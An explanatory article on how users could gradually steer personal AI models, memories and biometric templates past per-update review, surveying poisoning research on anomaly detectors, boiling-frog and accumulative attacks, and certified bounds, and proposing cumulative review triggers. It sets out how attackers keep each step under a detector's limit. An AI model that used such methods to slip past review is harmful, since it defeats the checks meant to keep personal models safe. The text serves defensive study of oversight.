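# Gradual steering of personal AI models by their own users, and review triggers that can catch it

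## Personal models, small updates and the limits of per-update review

A personal model is an AI system that serves one user and keeps changing in response to that user. The changing part may be a set of weights, a written memory or a stored template, while the large model underneath usually stays the same for everybody. Every change to the personal part is an update. Providers normally review a model before release, which means that people or an automated test suite check its safety. It is harder to decide when to repeat the review for a personal model, because a model that passed in January will have changed somewhat by June.

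One common-sense rule is to review any single update that looks large. This catches sudden changes, but a patient user can still move the model a long way in steps that each look small. Engineers use "drift" for any change in a model or its data over time, deliberate or not. Steering is deliberate drift, in which the user chooses interactions to move the model towards a goal.

### Adapters, memories and templates

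An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a provider adds to a shared base model and trains separately. The usual recipe is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Take one weight matrix W of the base model, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. LoRA leaves W alone and adds a correction built from two thin matrices:

W′ = W + s·B·A

Here B has 4,096 rows and r columns, A has r rows and 4,096 columns, and s is a fixed scaling number. With r = 8, B and A together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with almost 16.8 million in W. A provider can therefore store one shared copy of W and a separate B and A for each user.

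Kim and Kim (2026), in *SPRInG*, built a research system that trains such adapters continually. They took the dated writings of 100 researchers (paper abstracts) and 100 shoppers (Amazon reviews) and cut each person's history into five periods. The first period trains the first adapter, on top of a small open model from Google. In each later period the system starts from the previous adapter and trains it further on new material, though only on part of it. A "drift score" ranks the interactions:

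score = −log(p_adapter / p_base) + α·log(p_base)

Both p's are likelihoods of the text the user wrote, one under the base model with the current adapter and the other under the base model alone. Kim and Kim set the weighting α to 1. The first term is high when the adapter has not yet learned the pattern in the text. The second favours well-formed text, which keeps out gibberish. The highest-scoring 30% of interactions become training data. On abstracts, adapters trained this way came closer to what the users went on to write than adapters trained on everything (0.324 against 0.300 on a word-overlap measure). On reviews, the gain was slight (0.313 against 0.309).

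Despite its name, the drift score would not serve as a safety alarm. It ranks interactions within one period and passes the top 30% whether the user has changed a great deal or hardly at all. It takes no measurement of how far the adapter has moved, and its points of comparison are the base model and the latest adapter, never a version that somebody reviewed. Kim and Kim do not claim otherwise. They list "preference poisoning" and drift towards harmful objectives among the risks of their approach, and they recommend that future systems add safety filters and anomaly detection. (Data poisoning, the general term, means supplying training data chosen to change what a model learns.)

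Private adapters also take up storage. In *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) report that one standard design uses 4.19 million parameters per user, or 8.60 gigabytes for 1,024 users. Their own design stores a bank of shared components and fits only eight numbers, or 16 bytes, to each person. The total for 1,024 users is about 151 megabytes, nearly all of it shared. They suggest that separating shared and individual parts could support targeted auditing, and eight numbers are easier to compare from month to month than four million. But the user's history also selects which shared components are used, so an audit would have to cover that history too, because the model's behaviour towards a user can change while the eight numbers stay the same.

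The second form, written long-term memory, is the one most people have encountered. ChatGPT has had it since April 2024, at first as a list of saved notes that depended on strong cues such as "remember this". A year later, OpenAI added a background process that writes memories from past chats. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a post from June 2026, describes a much more capable version of that process, designed for "hundreds of millions of users" and for histories of several years. The rollout began on 4 June with paying users in the United States and later reached more countries and plans, according to Kosmo's *Neue Memory-Funktion*. The same article gives OpenAI's figure of about 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users at the end of September. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also takes notes on its users' preferences and feedback, according to Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly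 Personalized AI*.

Memory matters more once an assistant can act. Shivam's *Chatbots to always-on AI* describes several persistent agents from autumn 2026, including OpenAI's Dots, Meta's Muse and Google's Gemini Spark, that keep working after the user closes the application. Dots and Muse also carry over context from earlier work. An update to such an agent's memory can change what it does with a user's email as well as how it phrases an answer.

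The third and oldest form is a stored template. A face-unlock system stores a set of numbers computed from the owner's face and compares each new picture with them. Some systems update those numbers after a successful match so that the template still works as the owner ages, grows a beard or starts wearing glasses.

In late 2026, memories and templates are in everyday use, while adapters trained continually for each individual are mostly limited to research, though that could change. *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, a mission statement by Thinking Machines, an AI company that builds tools for customizing models, objects that most AI in use is trained in a handful of places and then frozen. It argues that people can align AI with their own values only if those values are in its weights. The company concedes that anyone who can deeply reshape a model can also reshape it for harm.

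### Why providers would review by trigger

Suppose a provider runs 100 million personal models and each gets one update a week. Spending ten minutes on a human review of every update would take about 417,000 people working forty-hour weeks. An automated test suite that took one minute per model would need nearly 10,000 machines running around the clock. These figures are invented, and ChatGPT's user base would suggest a larger number of models, but no plausible adjustment would make it practical for people to review every update.

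The alternative is a trigger, a quick measurement of every update used to select which ones need thorough review. If it passes one update in 10,000 to human reviewers, 42 people can do the work. The trigger's threshold can't be set too low, because that would cause too many false alarms, in which the trigger fires on an honest user's change. In this example, a false-alarm rate of 1% would send a million honest updates to review every week.

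Let m₀ be the reference state, the last reviewed version of the personal model, let mₜ be the version after t further updates, and let d measure the distance between two versions. A per-update trigger requires review when the size of the latest update, d(mₜ, mₜ₋₁), exceeds a limit. A cumulative trigger requires review when the change accumulated over many updates exceeds a limit. Its simplest form uses the distance from the reference state, d(mₜ, m₀).

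Suppose the per-update limit is 1 unit and each weekly update moves the model 0.9 units in the same direction. After 50 updates, the model is 45 units from its reference state, and the per-update trigger has never fired. A cumulative trigger with a limit of 10 units would have fired at the twelfth update, when the total reached 10.8. Work on anomaly detectors includes a proof that small steps add up in this way. The drift is hard to notice in practice because the per-update trigger's log shows nothing unusual in any of the 50 weeks.

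The result also depends on how a trigger adds up the changes. Suppose a second user also makes fifty updates of 0.9 units, but in unrelated directions. The total distance covered by unrelated steps grows only with the square root of their number, so this model typically ends about 6.4 units from where it began, which is inside the cumulative limit. Summing the lengths of the steps would give 45 units for both users, whereas measuring distance from the reference state separates them, at least in this simple case. Real people's changes are not random, however. Kim and Kim found that researchers' abstracts had moved 0.104 from their starting point after one period and 0.278 after four, on a measure of meaning, so distance from the starting point also accumulates when people change honestly.

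A system that resets the reference state after each update has only a per-update trigger. Resetting it after each review is sound if the reviewers judge the model against a fixed standard. If they check only whether the model has changed too much since the last review, changes can accumulate across reviews as they did across updates, and ten approved moves of 10 units can add up to 100. The reference state should also include the version of the shared base model, since a new base can change the behaviour of every personal model at once without any action by users.

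A "unit" of change can be defined in several ways. For an adapter, it could be the size of the difference between two sets of weights, or between two versions' answers to a fixed list of prompts. For a written memory, it could be the amount of edited text. None of these measures danger directly. Ten new notes about restaurants change a memory file more than one line telling an agent to stop asking before it acts, but that line is the one that deserves review. The 0.9-unit example also assumes a steady push, which a real user may not manage because training can saturate, old material can fade, and the system may discard much of what the user supplies. How far real systems move under sustained pressure has to be tested.

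### The user who steers

The user of concern has only ordinary access. They can talk to the assistant, correct it, rate its answers and give it files, but they cannot edit the weights, the training code, the review trigger or the logs. They want a personal model that would fail review if they requested all the changes at once.

Ordinary access still gives this user a strong position, because the personal data are theirs. Mint's *ChatGPT may know more about you than you can actually realise* summarizes a study of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries donated by 80 volunteers. About 84% of the entries came directly from something the user had said, but ChatGPT wrote about 96% of them without an explicit request. Although the sample is small and self-selected, these figures suggest that users supply nearly all the raw material but have only an indirect say in what the system keeps. This makes steering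 less precise but still possible, since a user who sees that one conversation left no trace can have another.

The steering user may also know or guess the trigger's limit. Security engineers usually assume that an opponent knows the rules of a defence, and a limit that stays the same for years and applies to millions of accounts is hard to keep secret. Finally, a user willing to wait a year can change a model completely through fifty weekly updates, whereas a provider would have reason to notice the same change if it happened in a day.

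Unlike a user steering their own model, an outsider has to get material into a system that belongs to someone else, perhaps through a document or web page that the victim's assistant reads. The victim would object if they saw the result, so they can help the provider catch the tampering. OpenAI lets users review and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about them, which is a sensible safeguard against outsiders and mistakes. It does nothing against users who steer their own models, because they are the ones checking the summary.

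An honest user whose tastes change is harder to distinguish from one who steers the model deliberately. The honest user has no hidden goal and may not notice that the model has changed. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies harmful changes in agents' memories under a threat model with no attacker. Because honest and deliberate change can leave the same record of updates, a trigger cannot establish intent. It does not need to, provided that reviewers then judge whether the model is still acceptable, whatever the user's motives.

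### What providers disclose

As of October 2026, no provider is publicly known to have issued rules for re-reviewing personal variants of its models, such as a limit on accumulated change, a review interval or a definition of the reference state. There is also no publicly documented incident in which a user steered a personal model past a provider's review in small steps. This is weak evidence that no such rules or incidents exist, because companies may have unpublished internal rules and successful gradual steering would not have set off an alarm.

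Meta states that a system named Sentinel monitors Muse's behaviour, as Shivam notes. Monitoring what the agent does is useful, but it does not replace testing the agent again after a year of accumulated memory. Muse's permissions are more relevant here because some of them loosen with a user's history, a change that a cumulative trigger could track. In The Indian Express' *‘User should always be in control’* (2026), Vishal Shah, Meta's vice-president of AI products, explained that the agent starts out conservative and may ask for approval less often as it learns what the user is looking for. Purchases and messages sent on the user's behalf always need explicit approval, regardless of history. These fixed permissions limit the damage but do not measure drift. They are also meant to protect the user from the agent, and a user who is steering the agent will readily give approval.

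## Anomaly detectors that retrain on incoming data

An anomaly detector learns what normal activity looks like and flags anything that differs too much from it. Network operators use these detectors to spot intrusions, and factories use them to spot tampering with machinery. Normal activity changes over time, so the detector has to retrain, usually on recent data that it did not flag. A personal model with only a per-update trigger also learns from whatever passes. Some detectors are much simpler than language models, and researchers have proved how far a patient opponent can shift what one very simple design treats as normal.

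### A detector with a moving centre

In *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (2010), Kloft and Laskov analysed a detector that treats each item, such as a request to a web server, as a point in a high-dimensional space. Their journal article, *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2012), has fuller proofs and more experiments.

The detector starts with n normal points, their average c as its centre, and a fixed radius r. If a new point x lies within r of the centre, the detector accepts it and moves the centre slightly towards it. If x lies farther away, the detector raises an alarm and leaves the centre where it is. The radius corresponds to the limit of a per-update trigger for a personal model. Kloft and Laskov keep r fixed because an opponent could widen it if the detector also learned it from incoming data.

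The opponent wants the detector to accept a target point A that lies outside the radius. They can send new data but cannot edit or delete what the detector has stored, which is roughly the position of a user with ordinary access. Kloft and Laskov also assume that the opponent knows the method and the current centre. They measure the opponent's progress by the relative displacement:

D_i = (c_i − c₀)·a / r

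Here c₀ is the starting centre, c_i is the centre after i further points, and a is a vector of length 1 pointing from c₀ towards A. The product measures only movement in the direction of the target, and dividing by r converts it to radii. If D = 3, the centre has moved three radii towards the target.

D is therefore a distance from a reference state, the starting centre c₀. A provider would not know the direction a in advance, so it would have to measure the whole distance between c_i and c₀, which is never smaller than the part in the opponent's direction.

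### How far small steps carry the centre

An attacker who wants to move the centre as fast as possible sends points on the edge of the accepted region, exactly r from the current centre, on the side facing the target. A point nearer the centre would move it less, and the detector would reject one farther out. The speed of the attack then depends on how much weight the detector gives to each new point.

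Suppose first that the detector keeps all its data. When the i-th new point arrives, it becomes one of n + i points in the average, so it moves the centre by r/(n + i). Adding up these shrinking steps gives

D_i = 1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Nelson and Joseph had already shown in 2006 that the effort required grows exponentially with the distance, and Kloft and Laskov reached this bound by a new proof. Solving it for i gives the number of points the opponent needs, which is at least n(e^D − 1). For n = 1,000, moving the centre one radius takes at least 1,719 points, two radii take 6,390, and three take 19,086.

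The drawback is that a detector with so much old data hardly responds to new data, which was the reason for retraining it. Most practical systems therefore give recent data a fixed weight. In the simplest version, the detector holds its window at n points by removing one point's worth of the old average each time a new point arrives:

c_new = c + (x − c)/n

Each point on the edge now moves the centre by r/n, however many came before it, and so

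D_i = i/n

With n = 1,000, an opponent needs 3,000 points to shift the detector by three radii, and the tenth radius takes no more points than the first. This is the proof behind the earlier example of fifty weekly updates of 0.9 units each.

The same formulas determine how quickly the centre follows an honest user, so a personal model that keeps all its data slows honest change as much as steering. Suppose an honest user adopts new habits that lie within the old radius, so that the detector accepts all the data. If the model keeps everything, the centre covers 95% of the distance to the new habits after about 19,000 points. With a fixed window, it gets that far after about 3,000. A steered shift of three radii takes nearly the same number of points in each design. More generally, in both designs, the amount of data that allows a steered shift of D radii moves an honest user's centre a fraction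 of about 1 − e^(−D) of the way to its new position.

In this model, the honest user's centre settles at the new habits, less than one radius from where it began, while the steered centre keeps moving. A cumulative trigger set at one radius would flag the steering user but not the honest one, although it would also flag an honest user who changed several times in the same direction.

### What share of the data the opponent supplies

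The figures so far assume that every new point comes from the opponent. A public web server also receives requests from thousands of other people, and their data hold the detector in place. To model this, Kloft and Laskov let each arriving point come from the opponent with probability v and from ordinary users otherwise. Ordinary points scatter around the starting centre c₀. With a fixed window, the expected displacement then changes as follows:

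E(D_{i+1}) = (1 − (1 − v)/n)·E(D_i) + v/n

The opponent pushes the centre forward by v/n per arriving point on average. The ordinary points pull it back by (1 − v)/n times the distance it has already moved, so the pull grows as the centre gets farther away. The two forces balance at

E(D) = v/(1 − v)

The expected displacement approaches this value but never exceeds it. If the target requires a bigger shift, the opponent should expect to fail even with unlimited time. Kloft and Laskov also prove that the random variation around the expected value approaches zero as the window and the number of points grow.

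| Opponent's share of the data (v) | Cap on the expected shift, in radii |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 100% | no cap |

The last row applies to personal models, because a model that trains only on its own user's data has v = 1 if that user is steering it. The pull towards the starting point disappears from the formula, and the displacement grows as i/n again. This is an inference from the mathematics of a simple detector, since Kloft and Laskov did not study personal models. But it suggests that personalization removes the protection that a shared system gets from its other users.

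By the same inference, a provider could restore some protection by mixing its own data into every update, provided those data represent the reviewed behaviour. The cap would be one radius if half the data came from the provider, and a third of a radius if three quarters did. Mixing in only 1% would achieve very little, because the cap would be 99 radii and 3,000 points with n = 1,000 would still move the centre about 2.9 radii, almost as far as without any provider data.

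Mixing also gives honest users less personalization. When half the data comes from the provider, the centre settles halfway between the reference state and the user's habits, so the user gets half as much personalization as they would without mixing. The same proportions may not hold in a language model, and testing that would require experiments on language models.

### Which old data to discard

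A fixed window forces the detector to discard something whenever it learns something. One might hope that an unpredictable choice would spoil the opponent's plans. Suppose the detector removes a randomly chosen stored point x_old:

c_new = c + (x − x_old)/n

Each stored point is equally likely to be removed, so the expected value of x_old is the average of the stored points, which is c. The new centre is therefore c + (x − c)/n on average, as before, and the expected displacement is again i/n. Random removal makes individual runs less regular but doesn't change their average speed. Removing the oldest point is no better, because the opponent can work out in advance which point will be removed.

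Kloft and Laskov also considered a rule that seems harder to exploit, in which each new point replaces its nearest neighbour. This should preserve the variety of the stored data, since similar points would mostly replace one another. They could not derive a formula for the rule, so they simulated it with 100 starting points and 500 added ones, in spaces of 2 to 100 dimensions. The centre still moved at a steady rate. In two dimensions the rule performed about as well as keeping all the data, but it protected less as dimensions increased, and at 100 it was worse than blending new points into the average.

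The reason is that neighbouring points tend to be farther apart in spaces with more dimensions. With few dimensions, a new point usually has a close neighbour, and replacing one with the other barely changes the average. With many dimensions, even the nearest neighbour is far away, so each replacement moves the average much further. A written memory that merges each new note with the most similar old one follows a comparable rule, and language can vary in many ways, so it would be unwise to rely on merging as a defence.

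Against an opponent with full control, Kloft and Laskov advise choosing a large window, which slows the drift but doesn't stop it. The larger window again slows honest adaptation by the same factor.

### Rejected honest data as a warning sign

The cap of v/(1 − v) assumes that the detector learns from every ordinary point, no matter how far the centre has moved. This becomes less realistic as the attack proceeds. As the centre moves towards the target, some ordinary points on the opposite side fall outside the radius, so the detector rejects them and they no longer pull the centre back. The opponent's share of the data it learns from rises, and the centre moves faster.

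Kloft and Laskov turn this side effect into a defence. The operator tracks the false-alarm rate, which here means the fraction of ordinary points that the detector rejects. If the rate exceeds a limit α, the operator restores the detector to a safe earlier state. Under this rule, the expected displacement satisfies

E(D) ≤ (v + α(1 − v)) / ((1 − v)(1 − α))

When α = 0, this equals the old cap. With v = 5% and α = 0.5%, it is 0.058 radii instead of 0.053, so dropping the unrealistic assumption raises the cap only slightly as long as the operator enforces a low limit. The proof requires ordinary data to be spread symmetrically about the starting centre along the direction of the attack. Without that condition, a reset could itself favour the opponent.

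The rule is a kind of cumulative trigger, because it measures how well the current detector handles data that it handled well at the start, rather than the size of the latest step. A provider could do something similar for a personal model by keeping a fixed set of test requests with known acceptable answers, counting how many the current version gets wrong, and restoring the reference state when the count is too high.

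Such a test would work even when v = 1, as long as the test set did not come from the user. In the simple detector, if all the ordinary points lie within one radius of the starting centre, the detector will reject every one of them once its centre has moved more than two radii. An operator who tests the detector after each update would notice the problem well before then. The formula above gives no cap at v = 1 only because the one limit it includes is the pull of ordinary data in the training stream, and at v = 1 the stream contains no ordinary data.

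Steering is harder to detect with a fixed test set in a language model than in an anomaly detector. Moving the detector's sphere in any direction eventually pushes ordinary points out of it, but a user might change a language model's behaviour on one subject without changing its answers on others. The test set detects steering only in the areas it covers.

### Tests on real web traffic

Kloft and Laskov checked their results on requests to a web server at the Fraunhofer Institute FIRST in Germany. They drew a random sample of 2,950 from the 145,069 requests recorded over ten days. Their malicious requests were 69 examples of 20 known exploits, inputs that make a vulnerable program run an intruder's code. They represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained.

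In the first experiment, the opponent supplied all the new data to a detector with a window of 250 points and the nearest-neighbour rule. The opponent got all 20 exploits accepted, each after replacing between 2% and 35% of the window, or roughly 5 to 90 requests. The centre moved about half as fast as the formula i/n predicts. Kloft and Laskov attribute the shortfall to the approximations needed to turn ideal points into actual requests.

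So few requests were enough because the exploits lay close to normal traffic, between 0.058 and 0.179 radii from the edge of the accepted region. Even a cumulative trigger with a limit of one radius would have let all 20 through. A sensible limit depends on how close the nearest unacceptable behaviour is to the reference state, which a provider can learn only by testing the model.

If an opponent with limited control needs a shift of D, their share of traffic, v, must be at least D/(1 + D). For the 20 exploits, this minimum ranged from 5.5% to 15.2% of all traffic. That is a large and expensive volume of requests on a busy site, but a small fraction of what the user of a personal model already supplies.

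Simulated attacks agreed well with these predictions. The predicted minimum for the most distant exploit was 15.2% of the traffic, and the attack failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%. For the nearest exploit, the predicted minimum was 5.5%, and the attack failed with 4.5% and succeeded with 6%. Worst-case bounds are not usually this accurate, and the agreement suggests that the simple model left out little of importance, at least for this detector and server.

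The false-alarm defence was also practical. Kloft and Laskov measured the false-alarm rate on 500 requests held out of training and found that a limit of 0.5% would not disrupt normal operation. That limit is only two or three rejected requests out of 500, so a single measurement depends considerably on chance. They recommend storing incoming data, for example for 24 hours, and retraining only when there is enough to estimate the rate with confidence. A provider of personal models could delay its updates in the same way, although a single user produces far less data in a day than a web server receives.

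### The boiling frog

A "boiling frog" attack begins with a small disturbance and enlarges it each time the detector retrains. The name comes from *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, a 2009 study of detectors that monitor traffic across backbone networks, the high-capacity links that connect large parts of the internet. It refers to the fable of a frog that jumps out of hot water but stays in a pot that heats up slowly.

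Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions in which data vary most. A detector based on PCA treats variation in those directions as normal and flags network traffic that does not fit the pattern. An attacker can therefore add meaningless traffic, called chaff, that varies in a chosen direction. When the detector retrains on this traffic, it begins to treat that direction as normal and is less likely to flag a later attack that uses it.

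The study compared short attacks with long ones and found that the long "boiling frog" version needed significantly less chaff and only moderately more time. The researchers also plotted the detection rate against the false-alarm rate across the full range of thresholds, and concluded that even small attacks could undermine a detector that otherwise performed well. The operator could not have solved the problem by choosing a better threshold, because the poisoning had damaged the model of normality that every threshold relied on.

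Gradual growth is especially effective against percentage limits. If a hypothetical rule allows any quantity to rise by up to 5% from one week's model to the next, the quantity can reach 11.5 times its original value after 50 weeks. The allowed increase grows with the quantity, so the opponent can take larger steps each week without breaking the rule. A limit on the distance from a fixed reference state does not grow in this way.

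### The frog that would not boil

A later study, *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020), reached a more encouraging result for detectors in industrial control systems, the networks of sensors, pumps and valves that run water plants and factories. The study's detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a stretch of sensor readings into a short code and then tries to reconstruct the readings from it. It learns to reconstruct normal behaviour well, so readings that it reconstructs badly raise an alarm.

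The operator periodically retrains the detector on new readings, leaving out any that raised an alarm. The opponent controls a sensor and can report false values. They know the network's weights, the detection method and the retraining schedule. They aim to get the detector to accept a particular attack, such as reporting that a full tank is nearly empty so that the plant keeps filling it. In doing so, they must not cause false alarms on normal data, which would alert the operator.

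Kravchik and Shabtai developed two methods for generating the poisoned data and tested them first on artificial signals. Both could make the detector miss an attack, but only for a small set of attack types and sizes. On SWaT, a widely used dataset from a water-treatment testbed, the detector withstood poisoning for all ten attacks relevant to the study's setting.

Several things may explain why this detector held up when the others failed. Physical laws connect the readings in a plant, so when a pump runs, the flow rises and so does the level in the next tank. An opponent who falsifies one sensor has to keep its readings consistent with those from all the sensors they don't control, which keep supplying genuine data. In the web-traffic case, the opponent wrote whole requests and could choose every feature of them.

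The second handicap for the opponent in the plant was that each false reading went to the controller as well as the detector, so the poisoning itself could affect the physical process. Earlier studies had let the opponent send the controller one value and the detector another, which Kravchik and Shabtai considered less realistic. Finally, the attacks the opponent wanted to conceal changed the readings by large amounts, whereas Kloft and Laskov's exploits lay just outside the boundary.

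Little of this applies to a personal model. Nothing like the laws of physics constrains how a user's stated preferences change, and there are no uncompromised sensors to compare them with. A provider might partly make up for this by checking the user's data against sources the user doesn't control, but an assistant that learns from conversation has few such sources.

Kloft and Laskov's bounds are stronger evidence than Kravchik and Shabtai's experiments because the bounds apply to every opponent who fits their assumptions. Kravchik and Shabtai showed that two methods failed against one type of detector on one dataset, and a better method might succeed. Their result is a good reason to think that structure in the data makes gradual poisoning harder, but it doesn't guarantee that an operator's detector will resist it. Researchers working on industrial systems have also developed tests that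 add up small deviations over time, which address gradual change more directly.

### Damage that stays hidden until a late update

In all of these cases the model changes steadily, so an operator who compares it with an old version could in principle see the difference grow. But Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, showed that a model's accuracy can stay almost normal for a long time and then collapse in a single update.

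Their main example is an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories. After training it normally for 20,000 updates, they fed it a single poisoned batch of 100 images as a comparison, which reduced its accuracy from 83.38% to 72.07%. An operator watching accuracy would notice such a drop and could stop the training.

In the accumulative version, the opponent slightly altered the images in 1,000 consecutive updates. The alterations kept the classifier accurate while preparing it to be badly damaged by one specific later batch. At the end of this phase, accuracy was 82.09%, close enough to its earlier level that the difference could easily pass for ordinary variation. The next batch, which contained only unaltered images, cut accuracy to 27.66%.

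The opponent in this study wanted to ruin a model, while a user who steers their own model wants it to keep working and gain some new behaviour. The opponent also had detailed access to the model's internal state, which a user with ordinary access lacks. The study therefore doesn't show that a user could do the same through conversation. It matters for review because the opponent's interference went unnoticed, and a model's current test scores may reveal little about how it will respond to its next update.

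A provider could catch damage like this by testing each new version before it replaces the old one. Such a test would have kept the broken version in the experiment out of use, because the damage was obvious as soon as anyone measured it. To recover from the damage, the provider would have to return to a version from before the 1,000 altered updates. Going back only one update would restore a version that had 82% accuracy but was still primed to fail, and the same clean batch would break it again. This is a reason to keep the last reviewed version, not just the latest one that worked.

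The experiment also shows that an average can mislead. The altered images made up only 4.76% of all the data the classifier had processed, because 40 rounds of clean training came before the two poisoned rounds, but the opponent altered every batch in those two rounds. A provider using a cap like v/(1 − v) has to calculate v over the data that currently influence the model. Counting the base model's enormous training set would make any user's share look negligible.

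Pang and colleagues report that their method evades common defences, including anomaly detection and gradient clipping, more easily than ordinary poisoning does. Gradient clipping limits the size of each update by shrinking large steps, whereas a review trigger would flag them for review. Clipping was also active in the main example and did not prevent the collapse.

### Bounds against an opponent who adapts

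Kloft and Laskov's proofs apply to one type of detector. A more general approach is to calculate a certificate, a proven upper limit on the harm any opponent can cause under stated conditions. Most earlier certificates apply only to an opponent who poisons a dataset once, before training begins. But a user who steers a personal model can watch how it responds and choose the next message accordingly. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) developed what they believe is the first general framework for certificates against such adaptive opponents.

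In this setup, θ is the model's current parameters. At each step a data point z arrives, and a fixed rule turns θ into the updated parameters θ′. With probability ε the point comes from the opponent, who can see the model's whole history and may choose any z from a permitted set. Otherwise the point is honest. The probability ε plays the same role as v above. A function ℓ(θ) measures how bad the model is with parameters θ, and the opponent tries to maximize the long-run average of ℓ(θ).

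One could not check every possible strategy individually. Bose and colleagues avoid this with a theorem that reduces the whole future to a single step. Choose any function λ of the model's state. Then the long-run average of ℓ is at most

C = the largest value, over all states θ and permitted points z, of E[λ(θ′)] + ℓ(θ) − λ(θ)

λ can be thought of as an account balance. By the definition of C, the harm in any one step is at most C plus the expected fall in the balance. Each step begins with the balance left by the previous one, so over many steps the rises and falls cancel, and the average harm is at most C. Every choice of λ gives a valid limit, so the task is to find one that gives a low limit.

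A small case shows how this works. Let the model estimate an average whose true value is 0, using the rule θ′ = (1 − η)θ + ηz, where η is the learning rate. (With η = 1/n, this is the fixed-window detector's rule for moving its centre.) Let the harm be the squared error, ℓ(θ) = θ². Assume that the opponent supplies all the data but that every point must lie within a distance R of 0. Now choose λ(θ) = θ²/η. Since θ′ is a weighted average of θ and z, its square is at most (1 − η)θ² + ηz². Putting this into the theorem gives

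θ′²/η + θ² − θ²/η ≤ z² ≤ R²

So the average squared error can never exceed R², even though the opponent controls everything.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that there is no cap when v = 1, because the two cases restrict the data differently. Kloft and Laskov's detector accepts points near its current centre, so the accepted region moves with the centre. In the example here, the permitted region stays fixed, and an average of points that all lie within R of a fixed place also lies within R of that place.

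A provider of personal models could likewise screen new training data for closeness to either the latest version of the model or the reference state. In the simple systems described above, only the second limits total drift when the user supplies all the data. Honest users would also reach the limit, and the provider could then review the model and move the reference state if the model was still acceptable. Applying this result to personal models is an inference, and it depends on finding a measure of closeness that captures what reviewers care about.

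Bose and colleagues used their certificates to choose the settings of a learning system, balancing its ordinary performance against its worst-case loss. To defend a system that estimates averages in 20 dimensions, they added carefully shaped random noise to each update. They tuned this defence on 10 randomly drawn distributions and tested it on 50 others, where the defended system clearly outperformed an undefended one.

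They then turned to linear classifiers, which weigh the features of an input to choose between two labels. On three standard image collections, they calculated certificates for opponents who supplied between 1% and 5% of the data. They also ran several attacks, and the harm always stayed below the certified limit. They also tested a simple reward model, a program that scores an assistant's answers so that training can favour the better ones. The settings made a large difference in this test, and poorly chosen ones left the reward model open to adaptive attacks.

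The classifiers rely on regularization, a small pull towards zero at every update. If the pull has strength σ and data points have length at most 1, the length of the parameter vector stays at or below 1/σ, whoever supplies the data. An adapter could have a similar pull towards its reviewed weights. However, the limit may be too loose to be useful. For the strengths that Bose and colleagues tried, from 0.003 to 0.06, it ranges from about 333 down to 17 times the length of the largest data point.

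ServiceNow's *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning*, a company post about the research, suggests applications such as fraud detection and protecting reward models. The proofs so far cover averages and linear classifiers. Bose and colleagues leave deep neural networks trained on human feedback to future work, and that includes an adapter on a language model. For now, a provider can calculate how far a user could push a simple detector, but has to test this by experiment for a personal language model.

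## Face recognition templates that update themselves

Face unlock is a working example of a personal model with a per-update trigger. A neural network turns each new picture, called a sample, into a list of numbers, which the system compares with the template it stored when the owner enrolled. Many systems also use the samples they accept to update the template, a process researchers call template self-update. A sample that differs too much from the template doesn't change it.

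### A strict limit that mostly stops honest users

In 2012, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, in *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems*, analysed a system whose template is the average of n enrolment pictures. It gives each new sample a similarity score:

s = 1/(1 + d)

Here d is the distance between the sample and the template. The system unlocks if s reaches an acceptance threshold, and it learns from the sample if s also reaches an update threshold θ, which is usually stricter. The condition s ≥ θ is the same as d ≤ 1/θ − 1, so the system learns only from samples within a fixed radius of the current template. The bounds on drift in anomaly detectors that learn from accepted data therefore also apply here.

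Biggio and colleagues compared two update policies that Kloft and Laskov had also analysed, an "infinite window" that keeps all the data and a "finite window" that holds n fixed. They tested both on webcam pictures of 40 people, with ten enrolment pictures per person. They set the update threshold strictly enough that no other person's picture passed it in the tuning data.

This limit was too strict for most honest users, whose own pictures varied so much that the system never updated their templates. Yet it did not stop an attacker with full knowledge of the system, who could choose samples just inside the limit. Across 1,560 pairings of attacker and victim, most attacks on the finite window completely replaced the victim's template after 10 to 20 samples. After five, the system accepted the attacker's undisguised face 10% to 20% of the time, up from about 1% at the start. Replacing a template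 under the infinite window took many more samples, but the early rise in acceptance was still significant.

In a follow-up study, *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates*, Biggio, Didaci and colleagues (2013) found the same weakness with other matching methods, several templates per person and attackers who lacked full knowledge.

Commercial systems add their own conditions. According to Apple's *Facial matching security*, Face ID may use the features from a successful match for a limited number of further matches, if their quality is good enough, before discarding them. It can also learn from a failed match that came close, but only if the user enters the passcode immediately afterwards. Face ID keeps the features from enrolment throughout.

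How much the expiry date helps depends on what the system compares each new sample with. If every sample has to match the enrolment data, the template can never reach more than one radius beyond it. If a sample can qualify by matching an earlier temporary one, successive samples can keep moving away from the enrolment data, even though each eventually expires. Apple's description leaves open which rule applies. Face ID data never leaves the device, so Apple cannot inspect templates centrally, and any review trigger has to run on the device. A provider that kept personal models on its users' devices would have the same problem.

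### How far accepted samples can carry a template

How far each accepted sample can move the template depends on how the system compares faces. Suppose a stranger's face lies 1.5 radii from the owner's average, and the same radius governs both unlocking and learning. The stranger can unlock the phone once the average has moved half a radius towards them. If the template began with ten pictures and keeps every sample, seven samples at the edge of the accepted region on the stranger's side are enough, because they move the average by 1/11 + 1/12 + … + 1/17, or about 0.51 radii. With 100 enrolment pictures, it would take 66 samples.

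Some systems compare a new sample with the nearest stored one instead of the average. The accepted region is then made up of a sphere around every stored sample, and each newly accepted sample adds another. If a stranger is 1.5 radii from the nearest enrolment picture, one accepted sample placed a full radius towards the stranger leaves only half a radius between them. The next sample can go another full radius. The limit on each step is the same as before, but the old samples no longer slow the movement.

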